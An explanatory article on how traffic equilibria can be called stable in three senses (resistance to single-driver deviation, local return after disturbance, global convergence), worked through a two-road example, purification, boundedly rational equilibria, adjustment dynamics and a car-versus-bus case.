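# Local, global and deviation-based stability of equilibria in games and traffic

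## What is being asked when a traffic equilibrium is called stable?

Traffic can be studied as a game because every driver wants a quick trip and the speed of a road depends on how many others are on it. An equilibrium is, roughly, a combination of choices that nobody has reason to change. Calling a traffic equilibrium "stable" can mean that traffic returns to it after a small disturbance, that traffic reaches it from any starting point, or that no single driver has a reason to leave it. An equilibrium can have one of these properties and lack another.

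### The routing game

In a routing game, the players are drivers and each chooses a route. Route flow is the number or share of drivers using a route. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) sets out the standard model: a network of road links, a fixed amount of traffic between each origin and destination, and a travel time for each link that never falls as the flow on it rises. The time on a route is the sum of the times on its links, and drivers affect each other only through congestion.

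The smallest useful example has two roads between the same two towns. Suppose 3,000 drivers make the trip each morning, and let x be the share who use road 1, while the rest use road 2. The trip takes 10 + 30x minutes on road 1 and 10 + 15(1 − x) minutes on road 2. Both roads take ten minutes when empty, but each extra driver adds 0.6 seconds to the trip on road 1 and 0.3 seconds on road 2.

| Drivers on road 1 | Share x | Minutes on road 1 | Minutes on road 2 |
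|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1/3 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,100 | 0.37 | 21 | 19.5 |
| 1,500 | 1/2 | 25 | 17.5 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 40 | 10 |

Traffic planners look for a Wardrop equilibrium, named after the British traffic researcher J. G. Wardrop, in which all used routes between two places take equally long and no unused route is quicker. Here the time on road 1 exceeds the time on road 2 by 45x − 15 minutes. Neither road can be empty at equilibrium, because the empty road would be quicker, so both roads must take equally long. This happens only at x = 1/3. The only Wardrop equilibrium therefore has 1,000 drivers on road 1 and 2,000 on road 2, and every driver takes 20 minutes.

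(An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Wardrop also considered the flows that make the average journey as short as possible, and in general those are different flows. In this example the two happen to coincide, because both roads take the same time when empty and both times rise in a straight line.)

Game theorists more often use the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. This is nearly the same as Wardrop's condition, which compares the current travel times on the two roads. That comparison is right if traffic is a continuum, in which a single driver has no effect on travel times. With finitely many drivers, the two conditions can differ, because a driver who switches roads also slows down the road they join.

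In the example, the correction is tiny. A driver who switches from road 1 to road 2 becomes its 2,001st user and takes 20.005 minutes. A driver who switches from road 2 to road 1 becomes its 1,001st user and takes 20.01 minutes. Each loses a fraction of a second, so the split of 1,000 and 2,000 is a Nash equilibrium as well as a Wardrop equilibrium. No other split is a Nash equilibrium. With 1,001 drivers on road 1, any of them would gain by switching to road 2, and with 999, any driver on road 2 would gain by switching to road 1.

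The correction would be large if the 3,000 drivers were replaced by three haulage firms, each sending 1,000 lorries in a single convoy. With one convoy on road 1 and two on road 2, every trip would still take 20 minutes, but a firm that moved its convoy from road 2 to road 1 would then need 30 minutes. In *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, the economists Beckmann and McGuire (1955) deliberately left out such players. They assumed that each road user takes traffic conditions as given, and they named large trucking enterprises and the armed forces as exceptions that would require altering the model.

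*Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) proves that, as the number of players goes to infinity and the weight of each goes to zero, the flows in all Nash equilibria converge to the set of Wardrop equilibria, which are the equilibria of the fluid model. This includes Nash equilibria in which drivers pick their routes at random. But *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) cautions that convergence may take a very large number of drivers, and that estimates of the remaining distance exist only under further assumptions about the cost functions. For 3,000 cars on these two roads, the fluid model is a safe approximation of the travel times. The fraction of a second it ignores matters only when the question is whether a driver who leaves the equilibrium loses any time at all.

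### Three tests of one equilibrium

An equilibrium passes the deviation test if no single driver can gain by leaving it (the weak form), or if any driver who leaves it alone would lose (the strict form). When both roads take 20 minutes, nobody gains by switching, and every Wardrop equilibrium passes the weak form by definition. In the continuum, the equilibrium fails the strict form because switching adds no time to a driver's trip. With 3,000 separate drivers, it passes because switching adds 0.3 or 0.6 seconds. Both forms can be checked from the two travel-time formulas, without knowing how often drivers reconsider their route or how much they remember of last week.

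Local stability concerns what happens after a small disturbance. Suppose roadworks push 100 drivers from road 2 onto road 1 for a morning and are gone by evening. If everyone then kept to the road they had used that morning, road 1 would take 21 minutes and road 2 would take 19.5. Whether the 100 drivers return to road 2, which is now faster, depends on whether they notice the difference and how they respond to it. A rule that fixes how choices change over time in response to travel times is called an adjustment process, and the travel-time formulas do not contain one.

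Several rules are plausible. Drivers might keep to the same road out of habit and never consider the other one. Then 1,100 of them stay on road 1 indefinitely, and traffic neither returns to the equilibrium nor moves further from it. Or drivers might leave the slower road a few at a time, with fewer leaving as the difference in travel times shrinks. Then the extra hundred gradually leave road 1 and traffic returns to the equilibrium.

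Now suppose that every driver takes whichever road was quicker the day before. The day after the roadworks, all 3,000 choose road 2, which takes 25 minutes, while the empty road 1 would take ten. The next day all 3,000 take road 1, and the trip takes 40 minutes. The day after that they all return to road 2. The swing continues indefinitely, so a disturbance of a hundred cars has become a permanent one of thousands. Mahmassani (2003), in *Beyond Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, showed the same oscillation on a two-route network, and then let only a fraction of drivers react each day. Depending on that fraction and the other parameters, the flows may diverge, keep oscillating or approach an equilibrium.

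Global stability concerns whether drivers reach the equilibrium from every possible starting point, including ones far from it. If the drivers split evenly one morning, road 1 takes 25 minutes and road 2 takes 17.5. Under the trickle rule, they reach the equilibrium from this split and from any other. Road 1 is slower whenever more than a third of drivers use it and quicker whenever fewer do, so every move is towards one third. Under habit, the drivers stay at the even split. If they follow yesterday's quicker road, they swing endlessly between the roads, as before.

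So the same equilibrium, on the same roads with the same travel times, is both locally and globally stable under one process and neither under another. A claim that it is locally or globally stable is therefore incomplete unless it names the process. Deviation-based stability can be claimed without specifying a process.

### Where the questions came from

Two-road examples are much older than this vocabulary. *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004) traces them to Kohl in 1841, Pigou in 1920 and Knight in 1924.

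To judge a road improvement, engineers had to forecast where traffic would go, usually by assuming some speeds and sending every vehicle down the quickest route. *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (Wardrop, 1952) objected that speed depends on flow, so redistributing the traffic changes the speeds the forecast assumed. Wardrop proposed equal journey times on all used routes as a likely outcome, because traffic might tend to settle into a situation where "no driver can reduce his journey time by choosing a new route". This reasoning involves two of the three questions, since it combines a deviation condition, given in the quoted words, with a claim about movement over time, that traffic settles there. Wardrop offered the second as an assumption, without explaining how drivers would get there.

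Beckmann and McGuire came closer to a separate definition of stability. They described equilibrium as consistency between traffic conditions and drivers' choices. For example, if a flow of 600 vehicles an hour produces a speed of 30 miles an hour, then exactly 600 drivers an hour must find the road worth taking at that speed. They called an equilibrium stable if traffic returns to the original pattern after any deviation that is not too large. This is local stability, although they did not use the term. They also asserted that a stable equilibrium exists if drivers minimise their costs and demand for travel does not rise with cost, but their verbal outline contains no rule for how drivers revise their choices.

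The omission matters because the paper also describes a way to compute the equilibrium after a change in the network. The procedure is to find the quickest routes at current speeds, put the traffic on them, work out the new speeds and repeat. Beckmann and McGuire thought that the existence of an equilibrium guaranteed that this procedure would end, at least after a modest change to the network. Taken literally, the procedure is the rule of following yesterday's quicker road, and on the two roads above, one driver too many on road 1 is enough to make traffic swing between them forever.

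Boyce (2003), in *Background, Context and Reaction to Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, dates the Beckmann and McGuire paper to 1953 and records that the journal *Traffic Quarterly* rejected it. With Christopher Winsten, the two then wrote a more careful book, *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, which the RAND Corporation issued in 1955 and Yale University Press published in 1956. Mahmassani reproduces the main passages of its section 3.3, where Beckmann and colleagues wrote that an equilibrium without stability "would be just an extreme state of rare occurrence". They distinguished stability "in the small", where forces restore the equilibrium after small deviations, from stability "in the large", the ability to reach an equilibrium from any initial position. Stability in the large mattered to them because it bears on whether traffic finds a new equilibrium after a big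 change, and because imitating the drivers' adjustment might serve as a method of computing the equilibrium.

They also saw that stability depended on how road users adjust, which they called "one of the big unknowns of road-user behavior". They thought they could only offer conjectures, and theirs was that well-informed drivers choose the route that was best at the last period's costs. In Mahmassani's account, they also assumed that the fraction of drivers who act on this shrinks as the difference between the routes narrows, which stops the swing from going on for ever.

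None of this drew on game theory. Boyce notes that the book did not cite Nash, and that it cited Wardrop but not for the principles of route choice. Charnes and Cooper first pointed out the connection between traffic equilibrium and Nash's work in 1958. The worry about deviation came from game theorists. In 1973 John Harsanyi observed that equilibria in mixed strategies, where players choose at random with fixed probabilities, seem unstable because any player can deviate without penalty even if all the others keep to their strategies.

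Li, Wang and Nie (2023), in *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational*, list the three questions together: whether the equilibrium can be restored after small perturbations, whether it can be reached from any initial position, and whether agents can deviate from it without penalty. They illustrate the third with two equally quick routes that share traffic in the ratio of 1 to 2, as in the example here. They interpret this split as each driver taking road 1 with probability 1/3 and road 2 with probability 2/3, with no selfish reason to keep to those probabilities. They set local stability aside in a parenthesis, noting that global stability implies it.

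## Will a single driver leave the equilibrium?

Both forms of the deviation test compare the cost of a player's present choice with the cost of another. For any game with finitely many players, let aᵢ be the choice player i makes at the equilibrium, and let Cᵢ(b) be the cost to that player of choosing b while all the others keep to their equilibrium choices. The weak form of the test requires

Cᵢ(aᵢ) ≤ Cᵢ(b) for every player i and every choice b,

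which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The strict form requires

Cᵢ(aᵢ) < Cᵢ(b) for every player i and every choice b other than aᵢ,

and an equilibrium that meets this condition is a strict equilibrium.

Let T₁(n₁) and T₂(n₂) be the travel times on two roads with n₁ and n₂ drivers. A driver on road 1 compares T₁(n₁) with T₂(n₂ + 1), or, in a continuum of drivers, T₁ with T₂. If both roads are in use, the equilibrium conditions are as follows.

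| | Finitely many drivers | Continuum |
|---|---|---|
| Weak form | T₁(n₁) ≤ T₂(n₂ + 1) and T₂(n₂) ≤ T₁(n₁ + 1) | T₁ = T₂ |
| Strict form | T₁(n₁) < T₂(n₂ + 1) and T₂(n₂) < T₁(n₁ + 1) | impossible |

With a continuum of drivers, an equilibrium in which both roads are used cannot be strict, because each road would have to be quicker than the other for its drivers to lose time by switching. A continuum of drivers travelling between two towns can be at a strict equilibrium only if they all use the same route and every other route is slower.

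### From three drivers to a continuum

Suppose only three drivers use the two roads of the running example, so that each is a third of the traffic. Road 1 then takes 10 + 10n₁ minutes and road 2 takes 10 + 5n₂. With one driver on road 1 and two on road 2, everybody takes 20 minutes. If the driver on road 1 moved to road 2, road 2 would have three users and take 25 minutes. If one of the others moved to road 1, road 1 would have two users and take 30 minutes. Every move would lengthen the mover's trip by at least five minutes, so the equilibrium is strict.

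Whether a Nash equilibrium is strict can depend on the number of drivers. If two more drivers join the same roads, making five, two splits are Nash equilibria and neither is strict. In the first, one driver on road 1 takes 20 minutes and four on road 2 take 30, and a driver who switches from road 2 to road 1 still takes 30 minutes. In the second, two drivers on road 1 take 30 minutes and three on road 2 take 25, and a driver who switches from road 1 to road 2 still takes 30 minutes. The two roads have different travel times in both splits, so with so few drivers a Nash equilibrium can be some way from a Wardrop equilibrium.

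As the number of drivers N grows and total traffic stays the same, each driver becomes a smaller part of it. If N is a multiple of three, the equilibrium has N/3 drivers on road 1. A driver who moves from road 1 to road 2 loses 15/N minutes, and one who moves the other way loses 30/N minutes. For 3,000 drivers, these are the 0.3 and 0.6 seconds found earlier. The equilibrium is strict for every such N because a driver who switches roads loses time, but that loss approaches zero as N grows and is zero in the continuum.

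### When every driver randomises

So far each driver has had a fixed road. The same three drivers could also use mixed strategies, each taking road 1 with some probability p every morning, independently of the others. A driver who takes road 1 then expects to find (N − 1)p others there, and one who takes road 2 expects (N − 1)(1 − p). The expected times are

road 1: 10 + (30/N)(1 + (N − 1)p)
road 2: 10 + (15/N)(1 + (N − 1)(1 − p)).

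A driver is willing to randomise only if these are equal, because otherwise it would be better always to take the quicker road. Setting them equal gives p = (N − 2)/(3(N − 1)).

| Drivers | Loss on leaving road 1 (fixed roads) | Loss on leaving road 2 (fixed roads) | Probability of road 1 (all randomise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.167 |
| 30 | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 0.322 |
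| 300 | 3 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.332 |
| 3,000 | 0.3 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 0.333 |
| Continuum | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

With three drivers, each avoids road 2 with probability 1/6 and expects a trip of 23 minutes and 20 seconds. Each trip would take 20 minutes if two drivers always took road 2 and the third always took the other road. The expected trip is longer because random choice produces that split on only about 35 per cent of mornings. On 58 per cent of mornings, all three drivers take road 2.

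This equilibrium passes the weak form of the test and fails the strict form, for any number of drivers. A driver could take road 1 every morning, some mornings or never, and the expected trip would be equally long. This is Harsanyi's instability problem, and any equilibrium in which players randomise has it, because a player randomises only between choices that are equally good. A driver who takes road 1 with probability 1/6 helps make the other two drivers indifferent, but has no selfish reason to choose that probability. Li and colleagues recount that Harsanyi and his fellow game theorist Reinhard Selten later named this problem among the main difficulties with the concept of equilibrium.

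With few players, a single driver can upset the mixed equilibrium. Suppose one of the three starts always taking road 1, which leaves their own expected trip time unchanged. For the other two, the expected trip is now almost 32 minutes on road 1 and about 19 on road 2, so neither has a reason to keep randomising. If both settle on road 2, the result is the strict equilibrium with fixed roads, and everyone is better off.

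With 3,000 drivers, one careless driver changes the others' times by less than a second. Problems could arise if all the drivers drifted in the same direction. If everybody's probability of taking road 1 crept up from 0.333 to 0.37, road 1 would become more than a minute and a half slower than road 2, although no single step would have noticeably delayed the driver who took it. Drivers would then have a reason to prefer road 2, but the deviation test does not show whether they would restore the old proportions.

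How far Harsanyi's objection applies to traffic depends on what the one-to-two split means. If a thousand commuters regularly take road 1 and two thousand take road 2, nobody randomises. With separate drivers, the equilibrium is then strict, because anyone who switched roads would lose a fraction of a second. If the split instead means that 3,000 commuters each choose at random and take road 1 one morning in three, as Li and colleagues interpret it, the objection applies in full. In the continuum model, the objection applies under both interpretations, since even a driver with a regular road loses nothing by switching.

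### Small random differences in taste

Harsanyi proposed an answer to his own problem, an idea game theorists call purification. He argued that no player knows exactly what the others want, and that small random variations in payoffs can make players' choices vary as if they were randomising deliberately.

Take the three drivers again. Each morning, each of them has a slight liking or dislike for road 1, worth anything up to d minutes in either direction, with all values in that range equally likely. The drivers know their own mood and not the others'. If each of the others takes road 1 with probability p, road 1 is slower on average by 30p − 5 minutes, so a driver takes it only when that morning's liking for it is worth more than that. The probability of such a liking must itself equal p, and solving this condition gives

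p = (5 + d)/(30 + 2d).

For moods worth up to a minute, p is 0.188, and drivers take road 1 when they like it by more than 37.5 seconds. For moods worth up to six seconds, p is 0.169, and the cutoff is about four seconds. As d goes to zero, p goes to 1/6, the probability in the mixed equilibrium. The choices would still look random to an observer, but each driver has a definite reason for each morning's choice. The other road would leave the driver worse off unless the liking is exactly at the cutoff, which has probability zero.

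This explains how drivers can use the roads in the equilibrium proportions without anyone intending it. It assumes that the variations are independent and that drivers correctly anticipate how often the others take each road. It also doesn't single out the mixed equilibrium, since the strict equilibria, in which each driver keeps to one road, survive the same disturbance. In those equilibria, switching roads loses a driver five minutes, and a mood that shifts the driver's preference by only one minute isn't enough to make switching worthwhile.

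Li and colleagues object that purification doesn't repair the mixed equilibrium, which is only an approximation to the equilibrium of another game, one with random errors added from outside. They also find its account of drivers' psychology odd near the limit. As the variations shrink, the two roads become practically equal to every driver, yet drivers still take one of them five times as often as the other. They cite Rosenthal's 1989 proposal that players use equally good options equally often and better options at least as often as worse ones. The equilibrium of the running example can't meet that standard. At a split of one to two the roads are equally quick, so half the drivers should be on each, but then road 1 would take 25 minutes and road 2 only 17.5. To meet the standard, road 1 must be both slower and less used, for instance with 1,200 drivers taking 22 minutes there and 1,800 taking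 19 minutes on road 2.

The stochastic user equilibrium in traffic research closely resembles Harsanyi's disturbed game. Each driver takes the route that seems quickest, given random errors of perception. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (2025) points out that the same mathematics fits drivers who perceive times accurately but also care about comfort or scenery. In both cases, the travel times are no longer equal. In the continuum version of the two roads, with errors of up to a minute either way, about 1,021 of the 3,000 drivers take road 1, which is 19 seconds slower than road 2. Giving every driver a definite reason for their choice therefore changes the equilibrium slightly.

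### Staying put, or copying others

A simpler reply is to assume that drivers never switch between equally good routes. If both roads take 20 minutes, each driver stays on the same road and the equilibrium proportions are preserved. According to Li and colleagues, Björnerstedt and Weibull (1994) held in *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation* that Nash's own account already includes this assumption. Many traffic models include it too. Under a rule that Smith proposed in 1984, drivers move from a slower route to a quicker one at a rate proportional to the difference in travel time, so switching stops when the difference is zero.

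The assumption rules out pointless moves, but it also rules out trying the other road out of curiosity. Suppose three in ten drivers on each road try the other one morning. Of the 1,000 on road 1, 300 leave, and of the 2,000 on road 2, 600 leave. Road 1 ends up with 1,300 drivers and takes 23 minutes, while road 2 takes 18.5. Random exploration pushes the split towards half and half because more drivers leave the busier road. Li and colleagues consider ruling out exploration a strong assumption, particularly in models where drivers are supposed to learn from experience. They think modellers need it only because the equilibrium would otherwise have Harsanyi's problem.

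Björnerstedt and Weibull showed that drivers can keep switching roads without changing the proportions if they imitate each other. In their process, the chance of switching to an option rises with how well it pays and with how many players used it in the last round. In a simple version, 1,000 drivers use road 1 and 2,000 use road 2, and the roads are equally fast. Three drivers in ten each ask another driver, picked at random, which road they take, and copy the answer if that road is no slower. On road 1, 300 drivers ask, and two thirds of them meet someone from road 2. On road 2, 600 ask, and one third of them meet someone from road 1. On average, 200 drivers move each way, so the split stays at one to two. The flows match because the larger road has more drivers who might leave but also more drivers to copy.

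If drivers copied each other without regard to travel times, the movements between roads would also cancel at any other split. Imitation of common choices explains why movement between equally quick roads does no harm, but it is the preference for quicker roads that corrects a wrong split. Li and colleagues report that Björnerstedt and Weibull proved that their process, which includes both imitation and this preference, is locally stable.

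The cost of this reply is in what drivers must know. They need some idea of how many others use each route, and Li and colleagues note that this isn't public information on a road network. Drivers who only copy also can't discover a road that nobody uses. If all 3,000 were on road 2, taking 25 minutes, none of them would ever meet anyone from road 1, where the trip would take ten. Pure imitation would leave them there, at a split that fails even the weak form of the deviation test. (Li and colleagues have an answer of their own, in which drivers' preferences reflect all the travel times they have ever accumulated. It belongs with the models of daily adjustment.)

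### Drivers who ignore small savings

People who stay put when the other road is equally quick may well stay put when it is a little quicker. *Transportation Network Analysis* gives the example of a driver who could save a tenth of a second, which isn't worth the burden of learning a new route. If every driver ignores savings up to some threshold ε, the deviation test becomes more tolerant, and traffic researchers call a state that passes it a boundedly rational user equilibrium. Massicot and Langbort (2024), in *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria*, give the exact condition: a route P may carry traffic only if

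time on P ≤ time on Q + ε for every other route Q between the same two places.

With ε = 0 this is Wardrop's condition. *On Boundedly Rational User Equilibrium in Transportation Systems* (Mahmassani and Chang, 1987) introduced the idea to transport research. Mahmassani and Chang studied commuters passing through a bottleneck and defined equilibrium as a state in which all users are satisfied with their current choices.

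In the running example, road 1 takes 45x − 15 minutes longer than road 2, where x is the share of drivers on road 1. For a threshold ε below 15 minutes, both roads must be in use, and the condition holds exactly when x is within ε/45 of one third. A threshold of 1.5 minutes therefore allows any of the 201 splits with 900 to 1,100 drivers on road 1, including the exact equilibrium of 1,000. With 900 drivers on road 1, roads 1 and 2 take 19 and 20.5 minutes, and with 1,100 they take 21 and 19.5. In both cases, no driver thinks switching is worthwhile.

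A driver who won't switch routes to save a minute is unlikely to stay on one just to avoid losing half a second, so the 0.3 seconds that make the equilibrium strict for 3,000 drivers can't hold it in place. The tolerant version extends the assumption that drivers never switch between equally good routes to drivers who could save a little time. It still relies on satisfied drivers staying where they are, and it doesn't answer Harsanyi's question of what holds the exact proportions.

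The range of acceptable splits depends on the threshold, or "indifference band", which nobody can observe directly. *Formulation, existence, and computation of boundedly rational dynamic user equilibrium* (2014) describes two ways to estimate it, by surveying road users or by working backwards from observed traffic. Some modellers express the threshold as a percentage instead of a fixed time. If drivers tolerate a trip 10 per cent longer than the quickest one, the acceptable splits in the example run from 875 to 1,129 drivers on road 1.

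With more than two routes, the average of two equilibria may not be an equilibrium. Suppose we add a third road that always takes 21 minutes and keep the threshold at 1.5 minutes. A split of 900, 2,100 and 0 drivers is an equilibrium, because the used roads take 19 and 20.5 minutes. So is a split of 950, 1,900 and 150, because the roads take 19.5, 19.5 and 21 minutes. Their average is 925, 2,000 and 75, and the roads then take 19.25, 20 and 21 minutes. This isn't an equilibrium, because the 75 drivers on the third road could save 1.75 minutes by switching to the first. *Transportation Network Analysis* concludes that no convex optimisation problem, the standard tool for computing a Wardrop equilibrium, can have exactly these equilibria as its solutions. Di, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Boundedly rational user equilibria (BRUE)*, argue for finding the whole set, since it shows how much the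 traffic on each link might vary.

Drivers can also lose more than the threshold for switching routes. Massicot and Langbort find that on parallel roads, drivers lose on average no more than ε compared with the Wardrop equilibrium. In the example the loss is much smaller, since the average trip at either end of the band takes 20.05 minutes instead of 20. But Massicot and Langbort also give a network with two outer routes and a middle route that shares a stretch of road with each. At the Wardrop equilibrium, half the traffic takes each outer route and every trip takes one unit of time. If everybody takes the middle route instead, each trip takes two units, and a driver who switched to either outer route would take one and a half. Drivers with a tolerance of half a unit therefore stay on the middle route, and each loses a full unit compared with the Wardrop equilibrium.

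When there are several equilibria, history can decide which one occurs. In *Bounded Rationality and Irreversible Network Change*, Guo and Liu (2011) tried to explain why traffic in Minneapolis did not return to its old pattern after the I-35W bridge over the Mississippi collapsed and a new one opened. They reasoned that if traffic always settles at an equilibrium and there is only one, undoing a change to the network must restore the old pattern. A lasting effect therefore requires more than one equilibrium, and indifference bands create several even with ordinary travel-time formulas. In their model, traffic moves towards the nearest pattern that drivers would accept at current travel times, and it stops changing exactly when it reaches a boundedly rational equilibrium.

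Suppose the two roads are at the exact equilibrium, with 1,000 drivers on road 1, and road 1 then closes for a year. All 3,000 drivers use road 2 and take 25 minutes. When road 1 reopens, it is empty and takes ten minutes. Drivers move back as long as switching saves them more than a minute and a half, so they stop when road 1 has 900 drivers. If road 2 had closed instead, drivers would have moved back to it until 1,100 remained on road 1.

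## Does the equilibrium return after a small disturbance?

After roadworks push 100 extra drivers onto road 1, any one of them would gain by going back to road 2. The deviation test doesn't show how many go back each day, or whether so many switch at once that they overshoot the equilibrium. To determine that, we need to specify an adjustment process and define "return" exactly.

### Staying near and coming back

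A state is Lyapunov stable if paths stay as close to it as one likes forever, provided they start close enough. It is attracting if paths from some region around it converge to it. A state with both properties is locally stable, also called asymptotically stable.

Let x(t) be the state of traffic at time t and x* the equilibrium. The exact conditions, as Iryo and Watling (2019), in *Properties of equilibria in transport problems with complex interactions between users*, give them in slightly different notation, are:

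- Lyapunov stable: for every distance a > 0 there is a distance b > 0 such that, if |x(0) − x*| < b, then |x(t) − x*| < a for all t ≥ 0.
- Attracting: there is a distance b > 0 such that, if |x(0) − x*| < b, then x(t) → x* as t → ∞.

An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if, for any distance we choose, such as 50 drivers, traffic stays within that distance of the equilibrium whenever the initial disturbance is small enough.

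If drivers keep to their roads out of habit, the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable but not attracting, since drivers who are moved to the other road stay there. If everyone takes the road that was quicker yesterday, the equilibrium is neither stable nor attracting, because one extra driver on a road makes everyone take the other road the next day, and they all keep switching daily after that. An equilibrium can also be attracting without being Lyapunov stable, if some paths that start arbitrarily close to it go far away before they return.

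### How quickly the two roads recover

Now suppose that drivers follow Smith's rule, with switching proportional to the time difference and to the number of drivers on the slower road. If x is the share of drivers on road 1 and k is the switching rate, then

dx/dt = −k x (45x − 15) when x is at least 1/3,
dx/dt = k (1 − x)(15 − 45x) when x is below 1/3.

Let k be 0.01, so that each day 1 per cent of the drivers on the slower road leave it for every minute they could save. With 1,100 drivers on road 1, that road is slower by 1.5 minutes, and 16 or 17 drivers leave it each day. With 900 drivers on road 1, road 2 is slower by 1.5 minutes, and about 31 of its 2,100 drivers leave it each day.

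To see what happens close to the equilibrium, write y for the deviation x − 1/3. The rule becomes

dy/dt = −45k (1/3 + y) y from above,
dy/dt = −45k (2/3 − y) y from below.

When y is tiny, it is negligible compared with 1/3 or 2/3, so deviations shrink at a rate of about 15k when road 1 has too many drivers and 30k when it has too few. The second rate is double the first because the drivers who correct a deviation always come from the slower road, and at equilibrium road 2 has twice as many drivers as road 1. An excess of 100 drivers on road 1 takes about 15 days to fall to 10 drivers, while a shortage of 100 takes about seven and a half.

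The deviation never grows, and it eventually dies out, so the equilibrium is locally stable. This assumes that drivers respond continuously as the difference shrinks, so they never overshoot.

### Linearisation

Dropping y where it stands beside a larger number is a simple case of linearisation, which replaces an adjustment process near an equilibrium with a simpler one whose solutions are known. With several routes, x is a list of flows and the process is dx/dt = f(x). The Jacobian matrix J records how strongly each flow's rate of change responds to each of the flows, measured at the equilibrium. A small deviation y then approximately follows

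dy/dt = J y.

The behaviour of this equation depends on the eigenvalues of J. An eigenvalue is a number λ such that Jv = λv for some direction v. If λ is real, a deviation along v is multiplied by e^(λt) after time t, so it shrinks if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. If λ is complex, the deviation swings around the equilibrium, and the real part of λ determines whether the swings shrink or grow.

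According to lecture notes from MIT, the equilibrium is locally stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and small deviations then die out exponentially. If any eigenvalue has a positive real part, the equilibrium is unstable. If no real part is positive but at least one is zero, the test is inconclusive. For example, dy/dt = −y³ and dy/dt = y³ both have eigenvalue zero at y = 0, but solutions of the first return to zero while solutions of the second move away. UC Santa Cruz's *Stability analysis of equilibria in nonlinear systems* sets out the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which justifies the linear approximation when no real part is zero. Near the equilibrium, a continuous and reversible distortion then turns the paths of the linear equation into the true paths.

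Even the two-road example falls outside this test. The slope of f is −15k on one side of the equilibrium and −30k on the other, so there is no single derivative to put in the matrix. With one variable, the equilibrium is still stable because both slopes are negative. With more variables, checking each formula separately is not enough, because paths may cross repeatedly between regions where different formulas apply. Iryo and Watling point out that most models of route adjustment have such a kink, since drivers move only from worse options to better ones. They know of no general method for the problem. They limited their analysis to two options and two groups of travellers so that they could draw the state of traffic as a point in a square and follow its path from region to region.

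Imitation removes the kink in this example. In Jin (2018), in *A dynamical system model of the traffic assignment problem*, the flow on a route falls in proportion to that flow and to how much longer the route takes than the average trip. For the two roads this gives

dx/dt = −k x (1 − x)(45x − 15),

and deviations shrink at a rate of 10k from either side.

Like any pure imitation process, this one leaves the split of traffic unchanged when all 3,000 drivers are on road 2. But if a few drivers tried road 1, their number would grow at a rate of about 15k. With k at 0.01, one driver would become 20 in about three weeks. Jin proves more generally that if the effects of traffic on travel times are symmetric, any state with a quicker unused route is unstable under this process, even if all the used routes take equally long.

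The speed of recovery thus depends on the rule, but traffic on the two roads returns to equilibrium under both rules. With only two options, any continuous rule that always moves people towards the quicker one, and stops only at an equilibrium, must bring traffic back to one third.

### Car against bus

Every driver who joins one of the two roads makes that road less attractive. But additional passengers can make public transport more attractive, because they justify more frequent buses, which shorten waits. Iryo and Watling list this Mohring effect among several reasons why a travel option may improve as more people use it.

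Suppose travellers choose between car and bus, and let x now be the share who drive. A car trip takes 20 + 10x minutes because congestion grows as more people drive. A bus trip takes 15 + 20x minutes because the bus runs less often when fewer people ride it.

| Car share x | Minutes by car | Minutes by bus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15 |
| 1/4 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 1/2 | 25 | 25 |
| 3/4 | 27.5 | 30 |
| 1 | 30 | 35 |

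There are three equilibria in the continuum. If everyone takes the bus, the trip takes 15 minutes and a lone driver would need 20. If everyone drives, it takes 30 minutes and a lone bus passenger would need 35. Both equilibria are strict. At an even split, everybody takes 25 minutes and nobody gains or loses by switching. (With 3,000 separate travellers, the even split isn't even a Nash equilibrium. A driver who switched to the bus would save 0.4 seconds, because one more passenger slightly improves the service.)

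Now apply the same switching rule as on the two roads. The car is slower than the bus by 5 − 10x minutes, so below one half people leave their cars and above one half they leave the bus. Near the even split, with y = x − 1/2, this gives

dy/dt ≈ 5k y.

At the equilibrium between all-bus and all-car, the eigenvalue is positive, so a small deviation in either direction grows and the equilibrium is unstable. Near all-bus, the share who drive shrinks at a rate of 5k, and near all-car, the share who take the bus shrinks at the same rate. These two strict equilibria are therefore locally stable.

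The set of starting points from which a process converges to an equilibrium is its basin of attraction. Here the basin of all-bus contains every car share below one half, and the basin of all-car contains every share above it. At exactly one half, traffic stays where it is. The drift can be slow at first. With k at 0.01, a town that starts with 51 per cent of travellers in cars takes about 15 weeks to reach 90 per cent, and one that starts with 49 per cent takes equally long to fall to 10 per cent.

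An equilibrium can be locally stable even if its basin is small. In this example both strict equilibria survive large disturbances, but with other numbers one of them might survive only a few defectors. A locally stable equilibrium can also be the worse outcome, as all-car is here, since the trip takes twice as long as it does at all-bus. A town stuck at all-car could get out if a temporary measure brought the car share below one half, because travellers would then keep switching to the bus by their own choice.

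In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) call this pattern bistability. In the model of imitation they discuss, it arises with two strategies whenever there is an unstable equilibrium at which people use both. The stability of the two ends doesn't depend on the exact switching rule. Sandholm (2012) shows that a strict equilibrium is locally stable if, near it, the growth of each choice is positively correlated with its payoff, and this correlation doesn't shrink to zero as the state approaches the equilibrium.

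### Drivers who learn from their own trips

So far drivers have known the travel times on both roads. *On the stability of an adaptive learning dynamics in traffic games* (Dumett and Cominetti, 2018) studies drivers who know only the times of trips they have made. Each driver keeps an estimate of the travel time on every route and picks a route by logit choice, a rule that gives routes with lower estimates a higher probability. The parameter r measures how sharply choice responds to the estimates. After the trip, the driver moves the estimate for that route part of the way towards the time it took and leaves the other estimates unchanged.

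Because choices are random, Dumett and Cominetti study the average motion of the estimates. This motion stops when every estimate equals the driver's expected travel time on that route. The random process converges to a locally stable rest point with positive probability, and to one that attracts from every starting point with probability one.

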